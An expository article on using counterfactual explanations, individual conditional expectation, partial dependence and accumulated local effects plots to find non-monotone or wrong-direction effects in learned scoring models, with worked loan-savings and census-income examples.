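# Counterfactual explanations and the discovery of non-monotone behaviour in learned scoring models

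## Scoring models, what-if questions and monotone effects

A scoring model is a function, usually learned from data, that takes recorded facts about a case and returns a number. Institutions use this number to rank or decide cases. Banks score loan applicants for the chance that they will repay, hospitals score patients for the risk of death, and welfare offices score claimants for the likelihood of fraud. Each recorded fact that the model uses, such as age or savings, is called a feature. For yes-or-no decisions, the institution also sets a decision threshold, the score at which the answer changes. A bank might approve every application that scores 0.60 or more and reject the rest.

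Hardly anyone can tell from a large model's parameters how it will score a given person, so people often ask what-if questions, such as what an applicant's score would be with another 2,000 in savings and everything else unchanged. What-if probing means deliberately changing a model's inputs and recording how the output changes, which requires only the ability to run the model. It has revealed behaviour that nobody intended, such as a predicted income that falls as a person's capital gains rise, and a liver-transplant score that drops when the patient also has cancer.

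### Monotone, non-monotone and wrong-direction effects

People who know a field usually expect a feature to move the score in a particular direction. In lending, for example, more savings should not hurt an applicant and more missed payments should not help. A feature has a monotone effect when raising it, with all other features fixed, never moves the score against the expected direction. *Why Groups Matter* (2024) gives the condition for a feature that should push the output up: f(x_i, rest) ≤ f(x_i + c, rest) for every c > 0, where f is the model, x_i the feature and "rest" all the other features. The inequality is not strict, so the output may stay flat as the feature rises. The paper's example is the probability of default, which should never fall as the number of past-due payments grows. For smooth functions, Chen and Ye (2023), in *How to Address Monotonicity for Model Risk Management?*,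 turn the condition into a test on slopes, which requires the slope in that feature to be at least zero at every possible input.

A feature's effect on a model's score can be wrong in two ways. It is non-monotone when raising the feature increases the score over one range and decreases it over another. It is a wrong-direction effect when the score moves consistently against expectation, for example if a loan score falls steadily as savings rise. A wrong-direction effect is still monotone in the mathematical sense, so a check that looks only for changes of direction will miss it.

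The words "all other features fixed" also matter, because the direction of a feature's effect can depend on the values of the other features. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes a hypothetical credit model in which more debt makes applicants less attractive below a certain income and more attractive above it. Each applicant's curve might then run in only one direction, but that direction would differ between applicants, so a monotone curve for one person does not establish a monotone effect for the model.

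An invented loan score shows a non-monotone effect in about the simplest form it can take. Hold everything about an applicant fixed except savings, and let the score run in straight lines between four points:

| Savings (thousands) | 0 | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.75 |

The score rises by 0.044 for each thousand in the bank up to 5 thousand, falls by 0.035 per thousand between 5 and 9 thousand, and rises by 0.054 per thousand after that. So someone with 9 thousand scores slightly worse than someone with 2 thousand.

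### Where a dip can come from

A linear model cannot produce this curve. Its score is a constant plus a fixed weight times each feature, so an extra thousand in savings adds the same amount wherever the applicant starts. If the weight comes out negative, the model has a wrong-direction effect, but no choice of weight gives a rise followed by a fall. Logistic regression passes the linear sum through an S-shaped curve to get a probability, and since that curve only rises, the argument still holds. (An analyst can build a dip in by hand, by adding the square of savings as a further feature, for instance.)

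Boosted trees have no such limit. They add up many small decision trees, each of which sorts cases by cut-offs and adds a constant to each group. One tree may add a little for savings above 3 thousand and another may subtract a little for savings between 6 and 11, and ordinary training does nothing to tie the signs together. Neural networks get there by another route. A common type of unit outputs zero up to some cut-off and then rises in a straight line, and three of these reproduce the savings curve exactly:

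score = 0.40 + 0.044·s − 0.079·max(0, s − 5) + 0.089·max(0, s − 9)

where s is savings in thousands. The negative weight in the middle makes the dip. An additive model, whose score is a sum of one-feature functions, can dip too, although there a user can plot each function and see it.

A flexible model can therefore represent a dip. Training produces one when the dip reduces the error on the training data, which can happen for several reasons.

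The simplest explanation for a non-monotone effect is that the relationship is real. Among pneumonia patients, very slow and very fast heart rates both go with a higher risk of death. *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2023) shows this with an additive model trained on hospital records. A model that forced risk to move in one direction with heart rate would be worse. In credit, the evidence is mixed. For *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, Koklev (2025) trained boosted trees on five public datasets, with and without forcing chosen features to act in the expected direction. On a set of more than 800,000 peer-to-peer loans, forcing three features lowered a standard measure of how well the model ranks defaulters above other borrowers by about 0.1%. On Polish company bankruptcies, forcing 41 of 64 features raised the mean squared error of the predicted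 probabilities by 12.9%. Koklev suggests that performance suffers more where the expected direction conflicts with the true relationship. That is plausible, but because 41 features were forced at once, we cannot tell from this result which expectations were mistaken.

Non-monotone behaviour can also come from confounding, where a feature is correlated with something that affects the outcome but is missing from the model's data. Suppose many applicants with 6 to 11 thousand in savings have just lost a job and deposited their redundancy pay, and the bank does not record job losses. They repay less often than salaried people with 4 thousand, so a model trained on the bank's records gives applicants in that range lower scores. This is correct as a prediction about the group in general, but wrong about a salaried applicant who increases her savings from 4 thousand to 7 thousand.

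Where training data are sparse, the shape of the curve depends on the model's built-in assumptions. Chen and Ye give an example with two features, the number of payments more than 60 days late and the number 30 to 59 days late. The true probability of default is 0.35 for a person with one of each and 0.40 for a person with two payments more than 60 days late, but the training data contain nobody with one of each. An additive model can fit every training case perfectly and still give the missing combination 0.50, even though the curve for each feature rises as it should. A borrower with one payment of each kind could then lower her predicted risk by letting the newer debt run another month, until both were more than 60 days late. Chen and Ye add that borrowers who learn this will avoid the missing combination, so later data may never correct the error.

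Filling in missing values can also distort the effects a model learns. In the pneumonia records, 91% of patients had no recorded heart rate, probably because clinicians tend not to write down normal readings, and the dataset coded the missing values as zero. No patient had a recorded rate between 38 and 125. The model therefore assigned its lowest risk to a heart rate of zero, and in the normal range, where it had no data, it interpolated between the dangerous readings on either side and predicted elevated risk. A second dataset, from intensive care, filled gaps with the mean instead. The P/F ratio, which measures how well the lungs get oxygen into the blood, was missing for 60% of patients because they looked healthy enough not to need the test. They were all assigned the mean of about 323, and the learned risk dips sharply at exactly that value. Chen and colleagues ran an automatic spike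 detector over the dataset's 13 continuous features and found a spike at the mean in four.

Finally, a model can overfit, which means it fits chance variation in its training data. If a narrow band of savings contains only 20 past borrowers, two more defaults than expected raise the observed default rate by ten percentage points, and a model flexible enough to fit the band will also fit this chance increase. Tree-based models are prone to this because nothing forces them to give neighbouring values similar scores.

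Neither the curve alone nor a good accuracy figure can distinguish these sources. The dip at 323 did little harm to measured accuracy because most patients at that value were at low risk. But it endangers the few seriously ill patients whose measured ratio is close to 323, because they get a reassuring score.

### Counterfactual explanations and what they are about

Besides plotting curves, one can find a dip by starting from a single rejected person. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed that institutions explain an automated decision by saying what would have changed it. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that she was denied a loan because her income was £30,000, and that she would have got it with £45,000. A counterfactual explanation is an input close to the original one that receives a different decision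 from the same model. Ideally it is the closest such input, under some chosen measure of distance, and various search algorithms exist for finding one. Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, give the example of Alice, a mortgage applicant who wants the smallest change that would move her across the model's decision boundary. They note that the advice depends on the bank still using the same model when Alice comes back.

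A counterfactual explanation describes the model and may not be true of anything else. Anyone with access to the model can check the explanation by entering the new numbers and seeing whether the decision changes. Wachter and colleagues state that such explanations describe only what the decision-maker believes, and give the example of someone who trusts a person for being a Capricorn. If a lender's model favoured Capricorns, it would be accurate to tell a rejected applicant that being a Capricorn would have helped, but this would not be evidence that Capricorns are more likely to repay loans.

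A loan applicant also needs at least two causal statements about the world. One concerns how her actions change her features. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, describe a lender that approves a loan when salary plus five times the bank balance reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 falls $25,000 short, and the counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But if people in her position save 30% of their salary, a raise to $85,000 also adds $3,000 to her balance, which is enough for approval, so the salary counterfactual overstates the raise she needs. A counterfactual can also understate the change needed. Barocas and colleagues point out that an applicant who raises her income by changing jobs resets her length of employment, which may be another feature in the model, so she may be rejected again.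 Algorithmic recourse is a change that a person could actually carry out and that would reverse the decision. Working it out takes causal knowledge that the model does not contain.

The other causal statement is about repayment. An applicant who borrows the missing savings from her sister changes her score by exactly as much as one who saves the money herself, but she does not become any more likely to repay the bank.

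### The savings example, worked through

Suppose the bank uses the savings curve above and approves applicants who score at least 0.60. An applicant with savings of 4 thousand scores 0.576. The score reaches 0.60 at about 4.55 thousand, so the advice from the nearest counterfactual is to save roughly 0.55 thousand more. She saves more than advised and returns with 7 thousand. Her score is now 0.55, and the bank rejects her again.

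The explanation correctly identified one approved point, but she read it as a minimum. The bank approves savings between 4.55 and 5.57 thousand, rejects everything from there to 11.22, and approves again above that. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) describe the same reading in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*. In their example, an applicant who has $4,000 in her account and is told she needs $14,000 will assume that more than $14,000 also works. To formalise this assumption, they call a set of approved inputs monotonically increasing in a feature if raising that feature from any point in the set, by any amount, keeps the score at or above the threshold t. The savings curve fails this condition at 4.55, because raising savings from there to between 5.57 and 11.22 leads to rejection. Experts make the assumption too. Verma and colleagues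 remark in passing that if an extra $10,000 of income would get Alice her mortgage, an extra $50,000 would as well, although their definition of a counterfactual does not guarantee this. And in the user study reported in *Explanation Navigator* (2026), four participants took the direction of a counterfactual change to be the feature's general effect.

Another applicant is identical except that she starts with 7 thousand in savings. She can reach 0.60 by going down to 5.57 thousand or up to 11.22 thousand. The lower value is closer, so her nearest counterfactual is to save about 1.43 thousand less. Barocas and colleagues discuss similar advice, a recommendation to earn less, and think it unrealistic that an actual credit model would learn such a relationship or be allowed to. The counterfactual is absurd as advice, but it is very good evidence about the model, because it refutes a monotone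 effect by giving two inputs that differ only in savings, where the model approves only the one with less.

The explanation "save less" does not by itself show which failure has occurred, because a score that fell steadily with savings, a wrong-direction effect, would also produce it. But the applicant with 4 thousand in savings should save more, while the one with 7 thousand should save less, and they are alike in every other feature. Together, these two explanations show that the score must rise with savings over one part of the range and fall over another.

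Whether anyone sees the odd advice depends largely on luck. Only applicants with savings between 5.57 and about 8.40 thousand get it. An applicant with 9 thousand, at the bottom of the dip, is told to save 2.22 thousand more, which sounds sensible. The search method matters too. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, distinguish strong counterfactuals, which are the closest inputs that get the other decision, from weak ones, which are any inputs that get it. They prove that a weak counterfactual puts no limit on how a sufficiently flexible model behaves at other points, whereas a strong one at least guarantees that every input closer to the applicant gets the same decision as she did. Practical tools search by rules of thumb and do not guarantee the closest point. If such a tool returned 11.22 for the applicant with 7 thousand, she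 would be told to save 4.22 thousand more, and nobody would suspect a problem.

Counterfactual explanations can reveal the dip only if the approval threshold is above 0.48 and no higher than 0.62, because they depend on the decision, which changes only when the score crosses the threshold. The lowest score in the dip is 0.48, so with a threshold of 0.45 the bank approves everyone with savings of at least 1.14 thousand. It tells rejected applicants to save up to that amount, and tells approved applicants who ask what would have lost them the loan that savings below that amount would have. These explanations are true, and the advice is safe to follow because saving more never loses anyone the loan, but the model still scores a person with 9 thousand below a person with 5 thousand. A threshold of 0.70 also hides the dip, since the bank then advises everyone with less than about 13.07 thousand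 to save more. A dip that never changes a decision can still do harm if the lender also uses the score for something finer, such as setting the interest rate.

One way round this within the method is to choose a target score. Wachter and colleagues define counterfactuals in terms of scores, and in one example they ask what would bring a patient's diabetes risk to 0.5, a target they picked themselves. For the lenient bank, one can ask what would lift the applicant with 7 thousand from 0.55 to 0.60. The answer is again to save 1.43 thousand less, although she already has her loan. But the person asking has to pick a target inside the dip before knowing that there is one. It is easier to run the model fifteen times, once for each whole thousand from 0 to 14, and plot the results. This gives the applicant's individual curve (the average of such curves over a dataset is a partial dependence plot),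 which shows the fall from 0.62 to 0.48 wherever the bank has set its threshold.

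## Census income: a prediction that falls as capital gains rise

A dip like the one in the savings example appeared in a demonstration Google published for its What-If Tool. The tool, launched in September 2018, lets people ask what-if questions about a trained model without writing code. As Wexler (2018) wrote in *The What-If Tool*, the post announcing it, probing a model often meant writing one-off code, which made it hard for non-programmers to take part.

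The user loads one or two models and a sample of records. She can edit any feature of a record and rerun the model, look up the most similar record that gets a different prediction, or plot the score against one feature. Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues (2019) describe the design in a longer paper, also called *The What-If Tool*. The tool uses only a model's inputs and outputs, partly because analysts often have access to nothing else.

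### Two models of the same records

The demonstration uses *Census Income* (1996), a standard practice dataset from the UCI Machine Learning Repository. It contains 48,842 records from the 1994 US census, each with 14 features such as age, education, occupation and weekly working hours. The task is to predict whether a person makes more than $50,000 a year. One feature is capital gains, the profit a person made that year by selling assets such as shares.

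*Visualize Partial Dependence Plots*, a tutorial by PAIR, the Google group behind the tool, compares a logistic regression and a deep neural network trained for this task. Each model scores the chance that a person earns over 50,000 dollars from 0 to 1. The logistic regression's score rises with capital gains over the whole range. The neural network's average score falls as capital gains go from 0 to 3,000 dollars, although large gains raise it.

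The contrast between the models is less informative than it looks, because a logistic regression cannot produce a dip unless an analyst builds one in. Its steady rise is therefore not evidence that the relationship in the data is steady.

The 3,000-dollar figure is also rough. By default, the tool plots ten equally spaced values between the smallest and the largest in the data. Wexler and colleagues report capital gains of up to 100,000 dollars, and ten points over that range lie about 11,000 dollars apart, so the plot can miss the dip entirely. The user can narrow the range by hand, but needs a reason to do so.

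### One person with two ways to a higher score

Wexler and colleagues examine one person, with capital gains of 3,411 dollars, on whom the two models disagree. The linear model predicts a high income, while the neural network's score is 0.336, below the decision threshold of 0.5. When the user increases the gains to 20,000 dollars and reruns the network, the score rises to 0.991. But the most similar person for whom the network predicts a high income has capital gains of zero. That person is also slightly younger and works more hours a week.

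The tool finds this second person by searching the loaded records, whereas many other methods generate a new input. For a numeric feature, the distance between two people is the difference in their values divided by the feature's standard deviation. For a categorical feature, such as occupation, the distance is zero if the values match; otherwise, it is the probability that two randomly chosen records share a value for that feature. A mismatch therefore adds more distance when most records have the same value. If 90% of records have one value and 10% have another, a mismatch adds 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, but with ten equally common occupations it adds only 0.1.

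The user chooses how to combine the distances d_j for the separate features:

L1 distance = Σ d_j

L2 distance = √(Σ d_j²)

The choice between L1 and L2 distance can change which record is nearest. A record that differs by 0.3 on each of three features has an L1 distance of 0.9 and an L2 distance of 0.52. A record that differs by 0.7 on one feature has a distance of 0.7 under both measures, so it is nearer than the first record under L1 but farther under L2. L1 is the default because Wexler and colleagues think it is more intuitive for non-experts.

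A real record has the advantage of describing a person who exists, but it usually differs from the original in several features. Here, the higher score might be due entirely to the longer working hours rather than to capital gains. The record is also only the closest of the 500 in the demonstration, and a much smaller change might flip the prediction.

The method works best when the nearest record differs in one feature. MIT students trained a linear classifier on records of stops by the Boston police to predict whether the officer would search or frisk the person. For many stops, the nearest counterfactual differed only in the date, the time and the officer's ID. The students had not planned to study the officers much, but concluded that the officer mattered more to the prediction than age, gender or race.

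### Individual curves and their average

Plotting the score against capital gains avoids the problem of several features changing at once. To draw one person's individual curve, the analyst takes that person's record, replaces the capital gains with each value on a grid in turn, runs the model each time and joins up the scores. If x is the value of the chosen feature and cᵢ stands for all the other features of person i, the curve is

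ICEᵢ(x) = f(x, cᵢ)

where ICE is short for individual conditional expectation, the name that Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) gave these curves in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*. A partial dependence plot, the older method, averages the curves over all n records:

PD(x) = (1/n) · Σᵢ f(x, cᵢ)

With 500 records and a grid of ten values, this takes 5,000 runs of the model for each feature. The value at 3,000 dollars is the average score the 500 people would get if they all had gains of 3,000 dollars, not the average score of the few who actually do.

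An average can be flat although the feature matters to everyone. Take two invented people whose scores respond to capital gains in opposite ways:

| Capital gains (dollars) | 0 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score of person A | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Score of person B | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The partial dependence plot is a horizontal line, but an extra 6,000 dollars raises A's score by 0.30 and lowers B's by the same amount. Goldstein and colleagues found this pattern in a model trained on clinical trial data from 156 patients with depression. The patients had received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine, and the model predicted how severe their symptoms would be after 15 weeks. Its average prediction was the same for both treatments, but switching an individual patient's treatment moved the prediction by up to three points in either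 direction on a standard depression scale. The model generally predicted better results from therapy for married patients and from the drug for unmarried ones.

A researcher using the What-If Tool on a model already in production noticed that the individual curve for one feature was completely flat for every record they looked at, although they had expected the feature to have a large effect. When they checked the code, they found a bug that kept the feature from reaching the model.

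The census network's average prediction falls between capital gains of 0 and 3,000 dollars, so at least some people's individual curves must fall there too. This does not mean that anyone's curve falls and then rises. Suppose one person scores 0.60, 0.40 and 0.40 at gains of 0, 3,000 and 6,000 dollars, and another scores 0.20, 0.20 and 0.50. Each curve moves in only one direction, yet the average goes from 0.40 to 0.30 to 0.45. A dip in a partial dependence plot may therefore come from mixing two groups of people, and only an individual curve can show that the score falls and rises for the same person.

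Wexler and colleagues then plotted the network's score while varying only the capital gains of the person with 3,411 dollars. The score was higher at zero and at large gains than at the small gains in between. This effect is non-monotone in the strict sense, and the difference in age and working hours cannot explain it.

### Scores for people who could not exist

Individual curves and partial dependence plots can both include scores for unrealistic combinations of features. To plot the effect of education, for example, the analyst gives every person in the data a doctorate, including the 17-year-olds. The training data contain no 17-year-olds with doctorates, so the model's scores for them depend on how it extrapolates. The partial dependence plot gives these scores as much weight as any others in its average.

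Goldstein and colleagues suggest marking each individual curve with a dot at the person's real value. In one of their examples, a neural network predicts the ratings of about 5,000 Portuguese white wines from chemical measurements. For many low-alcohol wines, the predicted rating falls as pH rises and then climbs again, an apparently non-monotone effect. The climbing part has no dots because no low-alcohol wine in the data had such a high pH. Goldstein and colleagues think the network was probably extending a trend from the stronger wines.

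Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, shows how badly this can distort an average. The test data had two features, x₁ and x₂, that were always nearly equal, and the true outcome was x₁ + x₂². Computing the partial dependence at x₁ = 0.2 requires scoring points such as x₁ = 0.2 and x₂ = 0.9, which lie far from any data. A decision tree overestimated the outcome there, so the plot was much too high at that end. Apley then trained neural networks on 50 fresh samples with added noise. The networks predicted about as well as the noise allowed, but many of their partial dependence plots were useless.

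One might instead average the scores of only those people whose real value is close to x. This avoids the impossible combinations, but people with large capital gains also tend to differ in age and education, and the effects of those differences would appear in the plot as effects of capital gains.

Apley's solution, accumulated local effects, is to average changes in the score over short steps. The analyst divides the feature's range into intervals with edges z₀, z₁, z₂ and so on. For age, one interval might run from 30 to 35. The analyst takes only the people whose real age lies in that interval, scores each of them at 35 and at 30, and averages the differences. Adding up these averages from the lowest interval to the one containing x gives the curve:

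ALE(x) = Σₖ (1/nₖ) · Σᵢ [f(zₖ, cᵢ) − f(zₖ₋₁, cᵢ)] − constant

The first sum runs over the intervals up to x, the second over the nₖ people in interval k, and the constant centres the curve on zero. No one's age changes by more than the width of an interval, so the inputs stay realistic. Each person's other features are the same in both scores, so their separate effects cancel. In Apley's tests, the curves were close to the true effects for the tree and for all 50 networks.

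The method is also faster, since it needs two runs of the model per record however fine the intervals are. Apley tried it on 30,162 of the census records with a model made of boosted trees. Each plot took about 9 seconds, against about 9 minutes for partial dependence. The two kinds of plot were nearly identical for age, education and working hours, so extrapolation did little harm there. (The predicted chance of a high income rose with age until about 50 and then declined, a non-monotone effect that few people would question.)

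For capital gains, the two methods would average over different people. About 90% of the records have gains of exactly zero, so people with no gains dominate the partial dependence plot at every value. With accumulated local effects, the first step up from zero uses only people whose actual gains are small. If the accumulated local effects curve also fell, extrapolation could not have caused the dip.

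Accumulated local effects are also averages, so they can mislead in the same way as partial dependence. Apley gives the example of a model whose score is x₁ times x₂, where the two features are positively correlated. Each person's curve for x₁ is a straight line with slope x₂, so no one's score falls and then rises. The partial dependence plot is flat, but the accumulated local effects form a U because people with low x₁ mostly have negative slopes and people with high x₁ mostly have positive ones. Apley considers it unclear which summary is more meaningful here.

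### Is the dip in the data?

PAIR suggests that the large number of zeros may explain the dip. Most people with gains above zero have either very low or very high ones. The network may therefore have learned to treat zero as a special value that carries no information, small gains as a sign of low income and large gains as a sign of high income. There are fairly simple ways to test this hypothesis. If it is right, the dip reflects a pattern in the records.

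The first check, which needs no model, is to compare the share of people earning over 50,000 dollars in three groups: those with no capital gains, those with gains of up to about 3,500 dollars, and those with more. If the share is lower among people with small gains than among people with none, the pattern exists in the data. The first record in Hugging Face's *uci adult income*, a copy of the dataset, fits the hypothesis. The person is a 39-year-old state employee with a bachelor's degree, capital gains of 2,174 dollars and an income of no more than 50,000. One record can't establish the pattern, but if a tenth of the 48,842 people in the dataset have some gains, there are nearly 4,900 to count.

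People with small gains may also differ from the rest in age or education, so the next step is to compare people who are otherwise alike. One way is to give the logistic regression an extra feature that equals 1 for anyone with gains above zero and 0 for everyone else:

log-odds = b₀ + b₁ · gains + b₂ · [gains > 0] + terms for the other features

Logistic regression turns a sum, the log-odds, into a probability. If b₁ is positive and b₂ is negative, the log-odds drop suddenly when capital gains are just above zero, then rise as gains increase. With b₁ = 0.0002 per dollar and b₂ = −0.6, for instance, they return to their starting level at 3,000 dollars. If training gives a clearly negative b₂, the drop remains after the model accounts for the other features.

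If neither check finds a drop, the dip probably comes from the network or from chance in its training. A test by Goldstein and colleagues could be adapted to confirm this. They designed it to check whether differences in shape between individual curves reflected real differences between cases or were a by-product of the learning method. They fitted a model in which all the curves had the same shape and used it to generate 19 artificial sets of outcomes. They then retrained the original kind of model on each set and hid the real plot among the 19 artificial ones. A viewer guessing at random would pick the real plot one time in twenty. The real plot was easy to identify for the depression trial and much harder for the wines.

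For the census network, the analyst would draw 19 sets of artificial labels from the original logistic regression, which has no dip, and retrain the network on each. If the dip in the network trained on the real labels is deeper than any dip in the 19 retrained networks, chance is unlikely to explain it.

If the dip turns out to be in the data, the network's lower score is a fair prediction about the group but a poor guide to what happens when one person sells some shares at a profit. The same is true of the lower score for savers with redundancy pay. PAIR leaves it to the people who build and deploy a model to decide whether such behaviour needs correcting. The answer depends on how the model is used. A statistician filling in missing incomes could leave the dip alone, but a lender using the score to set credit limits would penalise applicants for small profits.

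### Searching for the least monotone curve

The dip turned up in the tutorial because the tool can sort features by how much the score varies, and capital gains came first. A feature with a small overall effect but a sharp dip would have ranked much lower. Checking every curve is not practical either, because 500 people and 14 features make 7,000 of them.

Inouye, Leqi and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Dependence Plots*, developed a search for the curve that departs most from a monotone one. It starts from a record x₀ and moves in a direction v, which specifies the features that change and in what proportions. The search measures each curve by

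U(v, x₀) = min over monotone h of ∫ L(f(x₀ + t·v), h(t)) dt

where t is the distance moved, h is any function that moves in only one direction, and L is a measure of error such as the squared difference. U is therefore the error that remains after fitting the best monotone curve. The search looks for the direction, and if desired also the record, that makes U as large as possible.

Isotonic regression is a standard method for finding the best monotone fit. For the savings curve in the previous section, the scores at the four corner points were 0.40, 0.62, 0.48 and 0.75. The middle two are in the wrong order for a rising curve, so the method replaces both with their average, 0.55. Each is then off by 0.07, and the squared errors add up to 0.0098, compared with zero for a curve with no dip.

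Several features can change together in infinitely many directions, so the search is greedy. It begins with the single feature that gives the largest U, then tries rotating the direction towards other features, two at a time, and keeps the rotation that raises U the most. Limiting the number of changing features keeps the plot readable. To avoid unrealistic inputs, the analyst can estimate how common each combination of features is and cut the curve off where the combination becomes too rare. Inouye and colleagues give the example of a person with a high income who also receives social security benefits.

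On a random forest trained on loan data, the search found a direction with a utility of 0.0016, while the best of 10,000 random directions reached 0.0007. On artificial models where the least monotone direction was known, the search found it in 100% of cases with one changing feature, 97% with up to two and 98% with up to three.

The main example is a choice between three models for German loan applications: a random forest, boosted trees and a deep neural network. All three used the seven numeric features in the data and were about 62% accurate on test cases, so accuracy gave no reason to prefer one. For each model, Inouye and colleagues varied one feature at a time for 100 randomly chosen applicants and looked for the least monotone score curve. Even the worst curves were nearly monotone for the random forest and the boosted trees, but the neural network's worst curve was far from monotone.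 Plots chosen in the usual way, by how much the score varied, did not show this difference. Inouye and colleagues conclude that either tree-based model may be the better choice. That seems reasonable if the bank wants monotone effects, but a sample of 100 applicants only gives an estimate of the worst case.

They also used the search to check how well a neural network would work on a new group of customers. They trained it on 884 loans of more than 1,000 marks and tested it on 116 smaller ones. Its accuracy was 80% on the larger loans and 76% on the smaller ones, and its worst dips were about equally bad in both groups.

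Because h may either rise or fall, U is zero even when a feature steadily moves the score in the wrong direction, as when a loan score falls as income rises. Restricting h to rising functions for features that should raise the score fixes this.

Directions that change several features at once need more care. Suppose a score rises with income and falls with loan size, as it should. If both increase together, the score may rise at first and then fall, even though it responds correctly to each feature. A dip along such a direction is a reason to check the features one at a time, but it is not yet evidence of a defect.

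### The tool and the methods since then

The TensorBoard dashboard used to include the What-If Tool, but in 2023 its developers described the plugin as "unsupported" in their release notes and directed users to PAIR's newer *Learning Interpretability Tool*. The newer program began as a tool for language models and now also accepts images and tables. It lets users edit inputs and generate counterfactuals, and some of its newer examples deal with debugging prompts for generative models. Google released version 1.3.1 in December 2024.

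The new tool only partly replaces the What-If Tool for models like the census one. On the new tool's website, PAIR describes its support for tables as preliminary and recommends the What-If Tool for general-purpose models, so users of each tool are directed to the other. TensorFlow's *Model Understanding with the What-If Tool Dashboard* still explains how to download a trained census model and its data, and anyone who can run that model can plot individual curves with a few lines of code.

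*Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) uses Apley's approach to rank features by how much they matter to a model. Its rankings were more consistent from run to run than rankings that rely on unrealistic inputs when the models extrapolated poorly. When models extrapolated well, the two kinds of ranking were similar, but the new one took much less computing. Such a ranking could put capital gains first, but an analyst would still have to plot the curve to see that it dips.

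## Loan applications: how counterfactuals are generated and what odd advice reveals

A counterfactual search can reveal a relationship that nobody thought to plot. An analyst has to pick a feature before she can plot a curve, but in a counterfactual search she specifies the decision she wants, and an algorithm looks for changes to the application that produce it. Whether the search reveals such a relationship depends on the algorithm, because algorithms differ in how they measure the size of a change and how they look for a small one.

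### Following the slope

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights to reduce its error on fixed data. Wachter and colleagues keep the weights fixed and adjust the input instead. They minimise

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the applicant, x′ the candidate counterfactual, y′ the target score and d a distance. The algorithm starts from a random x′ and moves it in small steps that lower the sum. If the final score is too far from the target, the algorithm raises λ, which makes missing the target more costly, and tries again.

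The savings curve from the first section shows the effect of λ. The applicant with 4 thousand in savings scores 0.576 and needs 0.60. The distance is the change in savings, in thousands, divided by 2. With λ = 100, the best x′ leaves her savings unchanged, because any increase adds more to the distance than it takes off the penalty. With λ = 1,000 the search stops at a score of 0.594, and with λ = 10,000 at 0.5994. The distance term always keeps the score slightly below the target, so a bank with a threshold of 0.60 has to set its target a little higher, or applicants who follow its advice will still be rejected.

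The result also depends on where the search starts. For the applicant with 7 thousand, a search that starts between 5 and 9 thousand ends near 5.57, which reveals the dip. If it starts above 9 thousand, it ends near 11.22 and the dip goes unnoticed. Wachter and colleagues use several random starts and keep the best result, so they are less likely to miss the closest point, though they still can.

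Then there is the choice of distance. As Barocas and colleagues point out, features are rarely on comparable scales. Wachter and colleagues divide each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD):

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The MAD is the median of the values' distances from their own median. Incomes of 20, 25, 30, 40 and 200 thousand have a median of 30 and distances of 10, 5, 0, 10 and 170, so the MAD is 10. The standard deviation is about 69, almost entirely because of the highest income. Adding up absolute changes also tends to leave most features unchanged, which makes the result easier to read. But the formula fails when more than half the values are identical. Capital gains in the census data are mostly zero, so their MAD is zero and the distance is undefined. The analyst has to pick a substitute, and that choice affects how often capital gains appear in the explanations.

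Wachter and colleagues show how much the choice of distance matters with a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade-point average and entrance exam score. For each student, they searched for the closest inputs that would give an average prediction. When they measured distance by unscaled squared differences, the search returned race values such as 0.3 and −1.0, although the data contain only 0 for white and 1 for black. They then fixed race at 0 and at 1 in separate runs and kept the closer answer. In these results, one student's grade-point average went from 2.7 to 8.4, and another's from 3.7 to −1.6. Grade-point averages span a much narrower range than exam scores, so even large changes to them added little to the unscaled distance.

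With MAD scaling, the explanations left the grade-point averages unchanged and altered the exam score and, for the black students, also their race. The choice of distance had caused the impossible grades, but the change of race appeared under every distance tested, which is good evidence that the network itself used race. The explanations for white students never changed their race, although the same network scored them. Wachter and colleagues warn that a feature may matter even when an explanation leaves it unchanged.

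In the diabetes example, each feature stays within its range in the training data. According to one explanation, the person would have a score of 0.51 if their insulin level were 154.3. A reader also needs the original level to tell whether insulin went up or down, and so to spot an effect in the wrong direction.

### Several suggestions at once

The closest counterfactual may be something the applicant cannot do, and it tests the model in only one place. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced a method called DiCE that searches for k counterfactuals together. It minimises

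(1/k) · Σ loss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) · Σ d(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ · det(K)

where the cᵢ are the counterfactuals and K is a table with entries 1 / (1 + d(cᵢ, cⱼ)). The determinant of K rewards variety. For two counterfactuals at distance d from each other, it equals 1 − 1/(1 + d)², which is 0 if they are identical, 0.75 at distance 1 and 0.94 at distance 3.

The loss is zero once the score is safely past the threshold. A loss that kept rewarding higher scores would push incomes and other numbers to their extremes. After the search, a clean-up step resets slightly changed numbers to their original values as long as the decision holds, which removes some unnecessary changes.

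Mothilal and colleagues tested the method on 500 cases from each of four datasets, including loans from the peer-to-peer lender LendingClub. Nearly all the suggestions changed the decision. With ten suggestions per LendingClub applicant, the numeric features varied up to eleven times as much as with the comparison methods. The suggestions also lay further from the applicant's own values, as one would expect.

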